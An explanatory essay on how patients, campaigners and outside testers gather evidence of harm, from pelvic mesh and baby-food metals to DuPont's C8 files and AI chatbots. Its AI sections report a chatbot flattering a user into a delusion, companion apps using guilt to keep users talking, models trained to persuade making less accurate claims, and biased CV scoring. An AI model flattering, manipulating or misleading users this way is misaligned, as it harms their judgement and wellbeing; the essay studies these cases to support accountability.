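British patients harmed by valproate and pelvic mesh had trouble getting their own doctors to believe them. Valproate is an epilepsy drug that can damage a foetus. About one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a physical birth defect, and three or four in ten have developmental problems. Pelvic mesh is a plastic netting that surgeons implanted to treat incontinence and prolapse. Some women developed severe, lasting pain, and many said doctors told them the pain was normal or imaginary.

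Janet Williams and Emma Murphy, mothers of children affected by valproate, founded a campaign about the drug in 2012. Kath Sansom, a journalist with mesh complications, started Sling the Mesh in 2015. Women who had each been told their problem was unusual found thousands of others describing the same thing. In 2018 the government commissioned a review under Julia Cumberlege, a member of the House of Lords, which heard from more than 700 affected people. Its 2020 report, *First Do No Harm*, concluded that the health system had failed to listen to them.

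The campaigners won a pause in mesh operations for incontinence in 2018, while the review was still under way. When the review ended, they got a government apology. They also got a Patient Safety Commissioner, but the government rejected the review's proposal for an agency to compensate people. In 2024 the commissioner was still recommending initial payments of £100,000 to people harmed by valproate and £20,000 to those harmed by mesh.

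A patients' group can collect thousands of testimonies about mesh, but it cannot supply the denominator, the total number of women who had mesh fitted. Hospital records suggest that about 100,000 women in England had a mesh tape fitted for incontinence between 2008 and 2017. A patients' group also cannot establish what share of operations went well, because women who had no problems have little reason to join. The review therefore asked for a database that would record every implanted device at the time of surgery.

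The families who organised after the 1993 outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 had less to prove. Undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made about 700 people ill in four western US states and killed four children. Six-year-old Lauren Rudolph had died in San Diego some weeks before anyone made the connection. Washington state already required doctors to report the infection, and its officials traced the source in January. No single family or hospital could have found the source. Once laboratories had matched the bacteria from patients to those in the meat, nobody seriously disputed the cause.

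Bereaved parents, including Lauren's mother, formed Safe Tables Our Priority and used their accounts to press for new rules. In 1994 the Department of Agriculture declared the strain an adulterant in ground beef, which made contaminated beef illegal to sell, and began testing for it. Industry groups sued to stop the tests and lost. In 1996 the department required slaughterhouses to test carcasses for *E. coli* as a check on hygiene. These rules obliged producers to look for contamination that customers could not see. The parents were not the only cause of the changes, because the outbreak had also embarrassed the meat inspectors.

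### Chatbot transcripts

Someone harmed by a chatbot may have a better record of the exposure than anyone in Woburn had. The state closed the wells there before anyone had tracked the contamination over time, so researchers had to estimate each child's dose using a model of the water pipes. A saved chatbot transcript contains every message in order, often with the time it was sent.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than fifty times, and it kept encouraging him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed 200 of its messages and found that more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement. One such transcript is enough to disprove a claim that the product never behaves this way, and it can also give outsiders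 something to test. Families now suing chatbot companies rely on similar logs. The 85 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for ordinary conversations, where a chatbot may agree nearly as often.

A transcript also has gaps. It usually omits the developer's hidden instructions to the model and may not identify which version of the model was used. Users can crop a screenshot or leave out the message that prompted a disturbing reply, so a full export is better evidence than a screenshot, and the developer's own log is better still. Even a complete record of the conversation doesn't establish what the user would have done without the chatbot.

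Transcripts also can't establish a rate, no matter how many are collected. Suppose that 300 people send in conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, and that the service has 100 million users. The rate is three in a million if everyone affected came forward, but 300 in a million if only one in a hundred did. The investigators in Woburn could compare 12 cases with an expected 5.3 because a national survey had counted childhood cancers. Thousands of people in any group of 100 million develop psychosis each year for other reasons, and nobody can calculate the excess without knowing how many of them would happen to be heavy chatbot users.

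The people who come forward are also unusual because they recognised what happened. Brooks began to doubt his discovery only after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. If he hadn't, he would not have complained, even though the transcript would have been the same. To study manipulation, it would be more informative to collect conversations from volunteers recruited before anyone knows whether they were harmed, including those who are content. This applies Swan and Robins's advice about medical records to chat logs.

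### Pooled rejections

Rejected job applicants can also pool their experiences, but a forum for them has no successful applicants to compare them with. Parker and Rosen likewise needed healthy children as a comparison group.

A union or a university's careers office could do better by asking all its members to log their applications from the start. This wouldn't depend on employers cooperating or applicants suspecting discrimination. Suppose 200 applicants over forty and 200 equally qualified younger ones each apply for one job, and 40 of the older group and 60 of the younger get interviews. If age made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large would be about 2 per cent.

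The group could not tell from the log alone whether software or a human recruiter had caused the gap. It would also need to know which employers had switched the scoring on, just as the Harvard team needed the state's model to work out which homes received the well water. In Mobley's case, comparing logs kept by applicants to employers with and without the challenged features would show whether the age gap was wider where a feature was on.

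Pooling records takes people's time and reduces their privacy. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of computing researchers and people from communities affected by AI. Participants objected to research that relied on communities' unpaid labour, and worried about who would secure the data. A shared archive of failed job applications or confessions to chatbots would attract hackers, and a company being sued might demand to see it.

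### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents gather accounts from people who will never meet. The AIAAIC Repository, one of the largest, draws on an estimated 10,000 or more news stories, research papers, legal documents and other reports. It held more than 1,500 incidents and issues when *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) used it to classify harms. The AI Incident Database works in a similar way. Anyone can submit a link to a report, and editors review it and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

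Sorting the entries takes judgement. Abercrombie and colleagues had volunteers label the same AIAAIC entries separately, compared the answers, and rewrote definitions where the volunteers disagreed. They ended up with nine broad types of harm and sixty-nine narrower ones. A count of psychological harms, for example, therefore depends partly on what the volunteers counted as psychological.

The larger problem is the harms that never enter the database. Abercrombie and colleagues note that the public often fails to report harms, and that developers and deployers have little incentive to report them. Most entries depend on a journalist, researcher or lawyer having already taken an interest. A hiring model that slightly lowers older applicants' scores will not appear until somebody measures the difference, so the database can only record that discovery.

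More entries do not necessarily mean a higher rate of harm. If entries double in a year, AI may be doing twice as much damage, twice as many people may be using it, or more reporters may be covering it. The databases are more useful in the way that Young's list was useful to the state. They give investigators particular products to examine, and they let a person with a strange experience learn that it has happened to others. Researchers can also compare the entries with what companies tell their investors. To estimate a rate, a regulator would still have to get usage figures from the developer and look for harm among users who had not complained.

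## Tests run by outsiders

Outsiders can run a test before anyone has noticed a problem, whereas a record kept by affected people begins with something they noticed, such as an illness or a run of rejections. Testers need no help from the producer as long as they can buy the product or sample its fumes from outside the producer's property.

### Heavy metals in baby food

In spring 2019 the American campaign group Healthy Babies Bright Futures sent 168 containers of baby food to a laboratory near Seattle. The group's staff and volunteers from seven other non-profit groups had bought them in 14 metropolitan areas, from sellers including dollar stores and online retailers. The containers covered 61 brands and 13 types of food. *What's in my baby's food?* (Houlihan and Brody, 2019) reported that 95 per cent contained at least one of four toxic metals (arsenic, lead, cadmium and mercury) and that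 26 per cent contained all four.

Parents can learn from those percentages how common the metals are, but little about the danger. Crops absorb metals from soil and water, so homemade purée contains them too. The comparisons with a limit are more informative. Four of the seven infant rice cereals had more than 100 parts per billion (ppb) of inorganic arsenic, the limit that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed. No federal limit existed for 88 per cent of the foods. The tests covered fewer than three containers per brand on average, too few to rank the brands. Houlihan and Brody also published an estimate that children lose 11 million IQ points before the age of two because of lead and arsenic in their food. A consultancy calculated that figure for the whole population, and nobody measured the children who ate the tested foods.

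Three weeks after the report came out, the US House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy asked seven manufacturers for their test results and internal documents. PBS's *Congressional report finds some amounts of toxic metals in baby food brands* links the request to the group's tests. Four manufacturers complied, and their records revealed practices that testing the food could not. According to the subcommittee's *Baby Foods Are Tainted with Dangerous Levels of Arsenic, Lead, Cadmium* (2021), Nurture, which makes HappyBABY, sold every product it tested, whatever the result. Its own limit for inorganic arsenic in rice cereal was 115 ppb, above the FDA's 100. Hain, which makes Earth's Best, usually tested ingredients and not finished food. In August 2019 it had privately shown the FDA that every product it checked contained more inorganic arsenic than this method estimated, by 28 to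 93 per cent.

The subcommittee reported arsenic at up to 91 times the level allowed in bottled water, but that figure came from an ingredient Beech-Nut used, not a finished food. The ingredient contained 913 ppb of arsenic, so if it made up one per cent of a food, it would add about 9 ppb. Nurture's figures are harder to dismiss because they describe food it sold, including one product with 641 ppb of lead. Gerber and other manufacturers disputed some findings in the subcommittee's second report, published that September, according to *Congressional report exerts more pressure on baby foods industry* (Long, 2021).

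Walmart, Sprout and Campbell, which then owned Plum Organics, refused to hand anything over. The subcommittee said it was "greatly concerned" that they might be hiding even higher levels of metals. Grossman's unravelling argument relies on the same inference. It was more reasonable here than usual because the subcommittee could point to independent tests that had found metals in all three companies' products.

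### California makes the companies test

The subcommittee recommended compulsory testing of finished foods, with the results on the label. California was the first state to act on this (Trigg and Weisner, *New California Law on Baby Food Testing and Disclosures*, 2023). Since January 2024, *Assembly Bill No. 899* (California Legislature, 2023) has required manufacturers to test a sample of every batch for the four metals in an accredited laboratory, at least once a month. Since January 2025, they have also had to publish the level of each metal in each batch on their websites and keep it there until a month after the product's shelf life ends. Where the FDA has set a limit, the label must carry a QR code linking to the results. Shops may not sell baby food that breaks these rules.

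AB 899 closes the gap that Hain's slides revealed, because companies cannot comply by testing ingredients alone, and it also requires them to disclose the results. But it sets no maximum for any metal and does not cover infant formula. The laboratory only has to show that it can measure down to 6 ppb, so a company may report anything lower as "not detected". Healthy Babies Bright Futures' *What's in my Baby's Food?* found more than 1 ppb of lead, the limit that public health advocates prefer, in 83 per cent of its samples, but more than 10 ppb in only about a fifth. Some of the samples in between would appear on a company's website as containing no detectable lead.

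Many companies obeyed the law in a way that made the results hard to use. In August 2025 Consumer Reports, which tests consumer products, and the campaign group Unleaded Kids complained to the state. They had checked 39 brands and found that 16 gave straightforward access to their results, 21 put obstacles in the way, and two, Loco Bebé and Piko Provisions, had no results on their websites (Consumer Reports, 2025). For every batch of every product, Beech-Nut asked parents to type in three codes of up to 28 digits in total and then solve a puzzle to prove they were human. Little Spoon, which sells only by direct delivery, asked for a code that customers could not see until they had bought the food. A parent comparing ten products in a shop would have had to find and copy ten sets of numbers, and a researcher who wanted all the results would have had to buy everything.

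The campaigners called the state's first reply "unhelpful", according to Consumer Reports' *Food Policy Insider October 2025* (2025). In March 2026 the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, took up the complaint. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Companies of Responsibility to Disclose Heavy Metals* (2026) criticises websites that show results only to people who enter a code from the package. The accompanying letter from the California Attorney General (2026) quotes state guidance that shoppers should have the information before they buy, and threatens civil penalties. It does not say that requiring a batch code is illegal, which the campaigners had asked the health department to declare. A bill introduced in February 2026 would extend testing to infant formula, according to Daily Intake's *California AG issues warning letter to baby food manufacturers* (2026).

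Published results can also confuse people. A paediatrician quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California baby food labels will soon reveal levels of lead and mercury* (2024) expected parents to panic, because foods made from fruit and vegetables are likely to contain some metals. A level in parts per billion also doesn't account for how much the baby eats. Outside testers can help by choosing a threshold and applying it to every brand. KYMA's *Consumer Reports* (2026) reports that Consumer Reports did so again in 2026 and found 96 per cent of 48 foods below its level of concern, compared with only about a third in 2018. The same tests found phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastic, in 39 of the 48 foods, and microplastics in all 15 foods checked for them. AB 899 doesn't require tests for either, so only an outsider was likely to publish those results.

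The early measurements still have legal consequences. In September 2026 Plum Organics, which had stayed silent in 2019 under its former owner, settled a Texas investigation by agreeing to keep publishing its test results, according to Law360's *Baby Food Co. Will Keep Posting Test Results, Texas AG Says*. The next month Texas sued Gerber for more than $10 million over metals in food it sold between 2017 and 2019. Gerber replied that its food meets FDA limits and that it tests every product for more than 500 contaminants. Zimmerman (2026) notes in *Texas sues Nestlé’s Gerber over alleged heavy metals in baby food* that Ken Paxton, the attorney general who filed the suit, was then running for the Senate.

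### Buckets beside refineries

Baby food can be stored until a laboratory tests it, but people who live beside oil refineries have to sample a gas release before the wind disperses it, and inspectors often arrive too late. In 1994 the Unocal refinery at Rodeo, on San Francisco Bay, leaked a chemical solvent for 16 days and made many of its neighbours ill. Edward Masry, a lawyer who represented them, was overcome by refinery fumes on a visit to the area. When he rang the authorities, they told him their monitors showed nothing unusual. He hired an engineer to design a sampler that residents could afford.

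The sampler is a five-gallon plastic bucket with an airtight lid and a bag of inert plastic inside. The resident pumps air out of the bucket, and the drop in pressure makes the bag expand and draw in outside air through a valve. The sample never passes through the pump, so the pump can't contaminate it. After a few minutes the resident closes the valve and sends the bag to a laboratory, which separates the gases and identifies each by the mass of its molecules. Communities for a Better Environment, a California campaign group, improved the design and trained "bucket brigades" to use it. Volunteers with a strong sense of smell telephoned others who kept a bucket ready.

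The method spread to Norco, Louisiana, where a Black neighbourhood called Diamond lay between a Shell chemical plant and a refinery. Residents sued Shell and lost in 1997. Margie Richard, a retired teacher who lived near the plant's fence, and her group Concerned Citizens of Norco then began taking air samples, which contained industrial chemicals such as benzene. In 2000 Richard carried a bag of Norco air to a meeting in The Hague and invited a Shell executive to smell it. In 2002 Shell offered to buy the homes on all four Diamond streets and agreed to cut its emissions by 30 per cent and pay $5 million into a community fund.

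Shell did not concede that its emissions had made anyone ill. Gwen Ottinger's article *Buckets of Resistance* (2010) explains why the samples could not settle whether they had. A bucket records a few minutes of air, usually on one of the worst days, while many health standards apply to an average over a day or a year. If the limit on a chemical's yearly average is 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and the level is 100 for one hour a day and 1 for the other 23, the average is about 5 and the plant complies. A resident who samples during the bad hour will still correctly report ten times the limit. Company scientists used this mismatch to dismiss the buckets. Residents replied that nobody had been measuring the peaks they were breathing, and that their laboratory followed standard methods.

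The more lasting result of that argument was better monitoring by the companies. Unocal agreed to install instruments along its fence at Rodeo, and in 2017 California required refineries across the state to do the same and publish the readings in real time. Al Muratsuchi, who wrote that law, later wrote AB 899, the baby food law. In both cases, a small and imperfect set of outside measurements led to a requirement that producers measure continuously.

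Louisiana, by contrast, has restricted community air monitoring. The federal government began paying for such monitoring under President Biden, and the state legislature responded in 2024 with the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Community groups typically use cheap sensors that do not follow the methods the EPA approves for regulatory monitors. Under the act, a group can face civil penalties for collecting, using or distributing data that does not meet the state's requirements, according to Public Citizen's *Rise St. James v. Burdette*. Fines can reach $32,500 a day. A member of one New Orleans group said in Truthout's *Environmental justice groups sue over Louisiana law censoring air pollution data* that it had seemed "more prudent to remain quiet for a while".

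Six groups sued state officials in May 2025. According to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Louisiana hit with federal lawsuit for de facto ban*, the act prevents them from using their own data to warn neighbours or call for a clean-up. When the state asked the court to dismiss the case, Public Citizen argued that the act violates the groups' right to free speech and conflicts with federal law, which takes precedence. The state is reasonably concerned that cheap sensors can give false alarms. But regulators could address this by declining to rely on weak data or by checking with a better instrument, rather than by fining people who share readings, which also suppresses accurate ones.

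### Matched tests for bias

In a matched test, someone sends out two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses. Campaigners and researchers have used the method on landlords and employers for decades. The same test works on an AI model that scores CVs, and testers can submit as many CVs as they can pay for. The test also provides a comparison group, which a forum of rejected applicants lacks.

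*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang, Lin and Tai, 2025) tested five widely used models by having them score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than equally qualified white men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points, which an employer reading a few dozen scores would be unlikely to notice.

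Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern the same year, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added details to the prompts that a real employer might include, such as a company description and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in plainer tests, no longer removed the gap. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the size of a bias, and even the group it harms, can depend on wording that the deployer chooses and applicants never see.

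The number of applications a tester needs depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that software selects 10 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of another. That is a ratio of 0.8, the same four-fifths benchmark that appears in New York's hiring audits. The tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing a gap when none exists. With selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applications per group is roughly

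*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The term in square brackets is how much the results vary by luck, and comes to 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636. The squared gap between the two rates is 0.0004. The test therefore needs about 3,200 applications per group, or 6,400 in all. It would need about 430 per group if the second group's rate were 5 per cent, and about 13,500 if it were 9 per cent.

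Testers can reduce these numbers by submitting each CV twice, once under each name. Most pairs get the same answer both times and give no information about bias, so the calculation depends on the pairs that get different answers. If 4 per cent of CVs succeed only under the first name and 2 per cent only under the second, the gap is still two percentage points, but about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect it.

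Few outsiders could send one employer enough applications to reliably detect anything but a large gap in selection rates. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies, at most about 1,000 to each. If an employer selected 10 per cent of one group, a test with 500 applications per group would reliably detect a gap only if the other group's rate were about 5 per cent or lower. They could measure racial gaps across all the companies together much more precisely than at any one of them. AI testers can run hundreds of thousands of CVs through a general-purpose model, which may behave differently inside an employer's software, or a few hundred through the employer's actual system. Mobley's lawyers would need results from the actual system, or the logs.

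### Experiments on persuasion and companionship

Researchers test for manipulation by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing what they believe or do afterwards. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

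Persuading someone isn't necessarily manipulating them, since a chatbot may have better arguments. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because a user persuaded by false claims has not exercised much judgement. The experiment told the models to persuade, so it shows what a developer or deployer could make a chatbot do, but not that any product on the market does it unasked.

Researchers disagree about how much personal information helps a model persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 81 per cent higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little. Neither study gave a model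 months of a user's private conversations, which a companion chatbot accumulates.

Flattery is closer to what ordinary users encounter. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering replies about a quarrel became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated these replies more highly. This supports the suspicion that satisfaction surveys will miss this kind of harm and may reward it.

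Outsiders can test companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, more directly because anyone can open an account. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave to users who said goodbye. Roughly four in ten used tactics such as guilt or the promise of a secret to keep the user talking. In separate experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further conversation as a plain farewell. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment. One of the six apps used none of these tactics, which suggests that the other five could avoid them too.

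Parents' groups have run cruder tests. In 2025, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative had adults talk with Character.AI's chatbots for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. They chose the chatbots and the definition of harm, so this rate may not match what a typical child encounters. The test does show that a child's account gave access to such material, just as one contaminated jar shows that a factory's checks can fail.

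These audits work because the behaviour is common. With 200 goodbyes per app, a tester can easily distinguish an app that manipulates users 40 per cent of the time from one that does so 10 per cent. But if a chatbot encourages a delusion in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and many of them might have to last for weeks, as Allan Brooks's did.

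### What an outsider cannot reach

A sealed jar of baby food is the same product that the baby would have eaten, and two laboratories can split a batch and compare results. But a tester who opens a new chatbot account gets a system with no memory of them. The developer may also be testing different versions on different users, and may replace the model before the tester publishes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a sound audit can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

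The deployer's settings are even harder to reproduce. An outsider can buy access to the model inside a hiring product, but not to the job description, cut-off score and instructions an employer gave it. A university or union could ask an employer to run matched CVs through its live system, though employers with something to hide would presumably refuse.

Testers also can't substitute for real users. Paid participants know they are in a study and can leave when it ends, unlike a lonely person who talks to the same AI companion every night. Experimenting on people without telling them avoids that problem, but the lack of consent is a worse one. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich admitted posting more than 1,500 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to see whether the comments changed people's minds. The forum's members had not consented, and after an outcry the researchers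 decided not to publish. Only the developer can study real users at scale without deceiving them about whom they are talking to.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders need confidential access to models, records and staff. Most current assessments rely on public products and public information, which rarely reveal whether a company has withheld bad results. But a company that grants access can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Gerber had no such influence over people who bought its food in a supermarket to test it. Under the proposal, directors and some regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. That could reassure an insurer, but a weaker test with published data would be more useful to an injured user.

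### Terms of service and legal protection

An AI developer can close the account of a customer who tests its product, whereas a supermarket can't stop a customer from sending a jar of food to a laboratory. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to extract outputs automatically or bypass safety measures, and a serious test for bias or manipulation may require one or both. Companies rarely need to sue testers, because they can ban them. When the artist Reid Southen showed in 2023 that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce frames from films, the company repeatedly banned his accounts.

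American courts have given testers some protection. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles went to court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main anti-hacking statute. In March 2024 another judge dismissed the social network X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had counted hateful posts. He wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. Neither ruling requires a company to keep a tester's account open. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the companies' control of accounts, rather than the ban, was hindering them.

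The fullest proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), asks developers to promise that they won't sue people who test in good faith and report faults responsibly, or suspend their accounts. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter in support. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers as well as developers to create such protections, and would limit them to testers who follow established practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which a careless tester injures someone and nobody has to pay.

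Developers mainly object that they can't tell a researcher from an attacker. Someone who tries 500 ways to make a model explain how to build a weapon looks the same in the log whatever their motive, and if developers promised never to suspend researchers, any attacker could claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another independent body could vet testers in advance. Vetting would work for academics, but less well for a parents' group or a rejected applicant. It also seems unnecessary for most of the tests described here. Sending matched CVs or saying goodbye to an AI companion gives nobody a dangerous capability, so a developer could let anyone run such tests and require vetting only for dangerous ones.

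Privacy is another common objection, and sometimes a valid one, since a tool that collects other people's conversations could expose them. Companies have also overstated it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. The company cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

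## Internal documents obtained through courts and employees

An AI developer can close an outside tester's account, but it has to obey a court order to hand over its records. Those records cover months or years of real use, which a tester with a new account can't observe. However, usually only the other side's lawyers receive the records under a court order, and many are never released more widely.

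### From a company's files to the public

In discovery, a plaintiff can ask a company for even every record on a particular chemical since 1950, as long as the burden of finding the documents is proportionate. If the company refuses, the plaintiff can ask the judge to compel it. The company can withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, which are privileged.

Plaintiffs often can't publish the documents they get from a company in discovery. Judges routinely sign protective orders that let a company stamp its own documents confidential, and the plaintiff's lawyers may then show them only to people such as expert witnesses and the judge. A document is most likely to become public when a lawyer attaches it to a motion or shows it to a jury, because the public has a presumptive right to see what courts base their decisions on. The company can ask the judge to seal the document. In California's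 federal courts, it needs "compelling reasons" if the motion bears closely on the merits of the case, but only "good cause" if the motion concerns a side issue such as discovery. Newspapers can join a lawsuit just to argue for unsealing. If the case settles before anyone files the document, it normally stays private.

A published document still needs interpreting. A memo is good evidence of what its author believed at the time, but the author may have been wrong. A complaint that quotes the memo adds the plaintiff's reading of it, which remains an allegation until a judge or jury hears both sides. Companies often settle before that point, so lawsuits produce far more documents than findings.

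### Parkersburg: a chemical on nobody's list

Wilbur Tennant raised cattle beside Dry Run Creek, near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In the early 1980s the chemical company DuPont bought part of his family's land for a landfill, after promising to put nothing hazardous in it. By the family's account, almost 300 of their cattle later died. The New York Times' *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (2016) describes a video in which Tennant shows a mound of soapy froth on the creek and says he has taken two dead deer and two dead cattle from that spot.

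The Tennants appealed to environmental agencies without success and had trouble finding a local lawyer who would sue DuPont. According to HuffPost's *Welcome to Beautiful Parkersburg, West Virginia*, a neighbouring family suggested Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who had spent much of his career representing chemical companies. He sued in 1999, and DuPont sent him boxes of documents about hazardous substances at its nearby Washington Works plant, but nothing in them seemed to explain the deaths.

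Bilott then found a mention of PFOA, a PFAS that DuPont used to make Teflon and usually called C8. He asked for everything the company had on it. DuPont refused, and in autumn 2000 he obtained a court order. The company sent dozens of boxes of unsorted documents, more than 110,000 pages in all, some of them half a century old. Bilott spent months on his office floor arranging them by date.

Bilott's first requests had missed C8 because no regulator listed it as hazardous. In a letter to regulators, Bilott (2001) complained that DuPont had also used the missing listing to leave C8 out of its answers to officials, and that its filings called the chemical C8, FC-143, PFOA or APFO at different times. Someone suing an AI developer could similarly miss relevant documents by asking about "manipulation" when the team calls its work "retention".

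The files showed that DuPont had set its own limit of 1 part per billion (ppb) for C8 in community drinking water. Its tests of the public supply in Lubeck, next to the plant, had found 1.5 ppb in 1984, 1.9 in 1987 and 2.2 in 1988. DuPont bought the land where the wells stood, and the supply moved to new wells about two miles away. According to Bilott, DuPont then told its employees to stop sampling the old wells and to destroy any unanalysed samples. To remove the source of the contamination, it dug up about 7,100 tons of sludge containing C8 and put it in the unlined landfill above the Tennants' creek.

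In 1999 DuPont and the EPA set up a team of six vets to find out what was killing the cattle. DuPont chose three of them, including an employee who had worked for years on C8's effects on animals. Bilott found no sign that anyone at the company had told the EPA's three vets that C8 was in the creek, where DuPont measured up to 87 ppb that summer.

All this was strong evidence of what DuPont knew and when, but weaker evidence of what killed the cattle, because a high reading in a creek doesn't establish a cause of death. Bilott was also writing as an advocate, and his suggestion that DuPont let the releases continue for fear of losing its Teflon business was an inference from the files.

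### Putting the documents beyond a settlement

Bilott sent his letter in March 2001 to the EPA, the US attorney general and several West Virginia agencies. According to The Intercept, he enclosed more than 100 of the documents he had obtained through discovery. He asked the EPA to put the letter in a docket, a public file on a proposed rule. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving material to the government, and lost. The Tennants settled later that year on confidential terms, but the settlement could not make the documents secret again.

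Regulators took years to act on the documents. In July 2001 the EPA sent DuPont questions about C8, and the company understood that Bilott's letter had partly prompted them. In April 2002 the EPA told Bilott that it shared his concern, but that the drinking-water law did not regulate C8 (EPA, 2002). The next year EWG, an environmental campaign group, asked the agency to investigate why DuPont had not reported a 1981 finding of birth defects in two of seven children born to workers exposed to C8, or a 1984 finding of C8 in a public water supply.

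US law requires chemical companies to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk. In December 2005 DuPont settled eight counts with the EPA, seven of them for failures to report risks, some dating back to 1981. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. DuPont said the agreement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

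The docket also helped people who had no part in the lawsuit. The journalist Mariah Blake told IRE, an association of investigative reporters, that she could not have written her history of the case without the documents that lawyers had obtained.

### A settlement that paid for a study

In 2001 thirteen residents sued DuPont on behalf of everyone whose drinking water contained measurable C8. The two sides settled in November 2004, before trial. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes how $107 million from the settlement paid for water treatment, compensation and research. The residents' lawyers and DuPont agreed to distribute much of the compensation through a health survey. Anyone who could document a year's exposure, sick or well, could receive $150 for answering questions and $250 for giving blood.

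Over thirteen months, 69,030 people took part. *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population* puts participation at about 80 per cent of current residents. The payments gave healthy people a reason to join, which avoids the main weakness of patients' groups and collections of chatbot transcripts. Researchers could therefore calculate rates of disease, and they had a measured dose for each person, which the Woburn researchers had lacked. Participants' blood contained, on average, about six times the national level of C8. When a second laboratory's results differed from the first's by about 30 per cent, the project retested some 25,000 samples.

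A panel of three epidemiologists then had to decide which diseases had a "probable link" to C8, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not. Over about five years, it ran eleven studies, including follow-up interviews with 32,712 adults. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found a probable link with testicular and kidney cancer but not with any other cancer it considered. The panel also linked C8 to thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

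Both sides had agreed in advance to accept the results. DuPont could not deny that C8 could cause any disease the panel linked to it, though each claimant still had to prove that C8 had caused their own illness. In return, residents gave up claims over any disease the panel did not link to C8. Studies can miss a link that exists, so Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler's *The C8 Science Panel*, an account by lawyers for the residents, goes too far in saying the panel definitively excluded a link with every other disease.

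About 3,500 people could sue DuPont. When the company later disputed how much it had conceded, a judge warned that winning the dispute might expose it to claims from 75,000 others, according to Insurance Journal's *Fate of DuPont Chemical Lawsuits Rests on Wording in 2004 Pact* (2016). Juries sided with the plaintiffs in the first three cases to reach a verdict. In February 2017, DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle the remaining cases.

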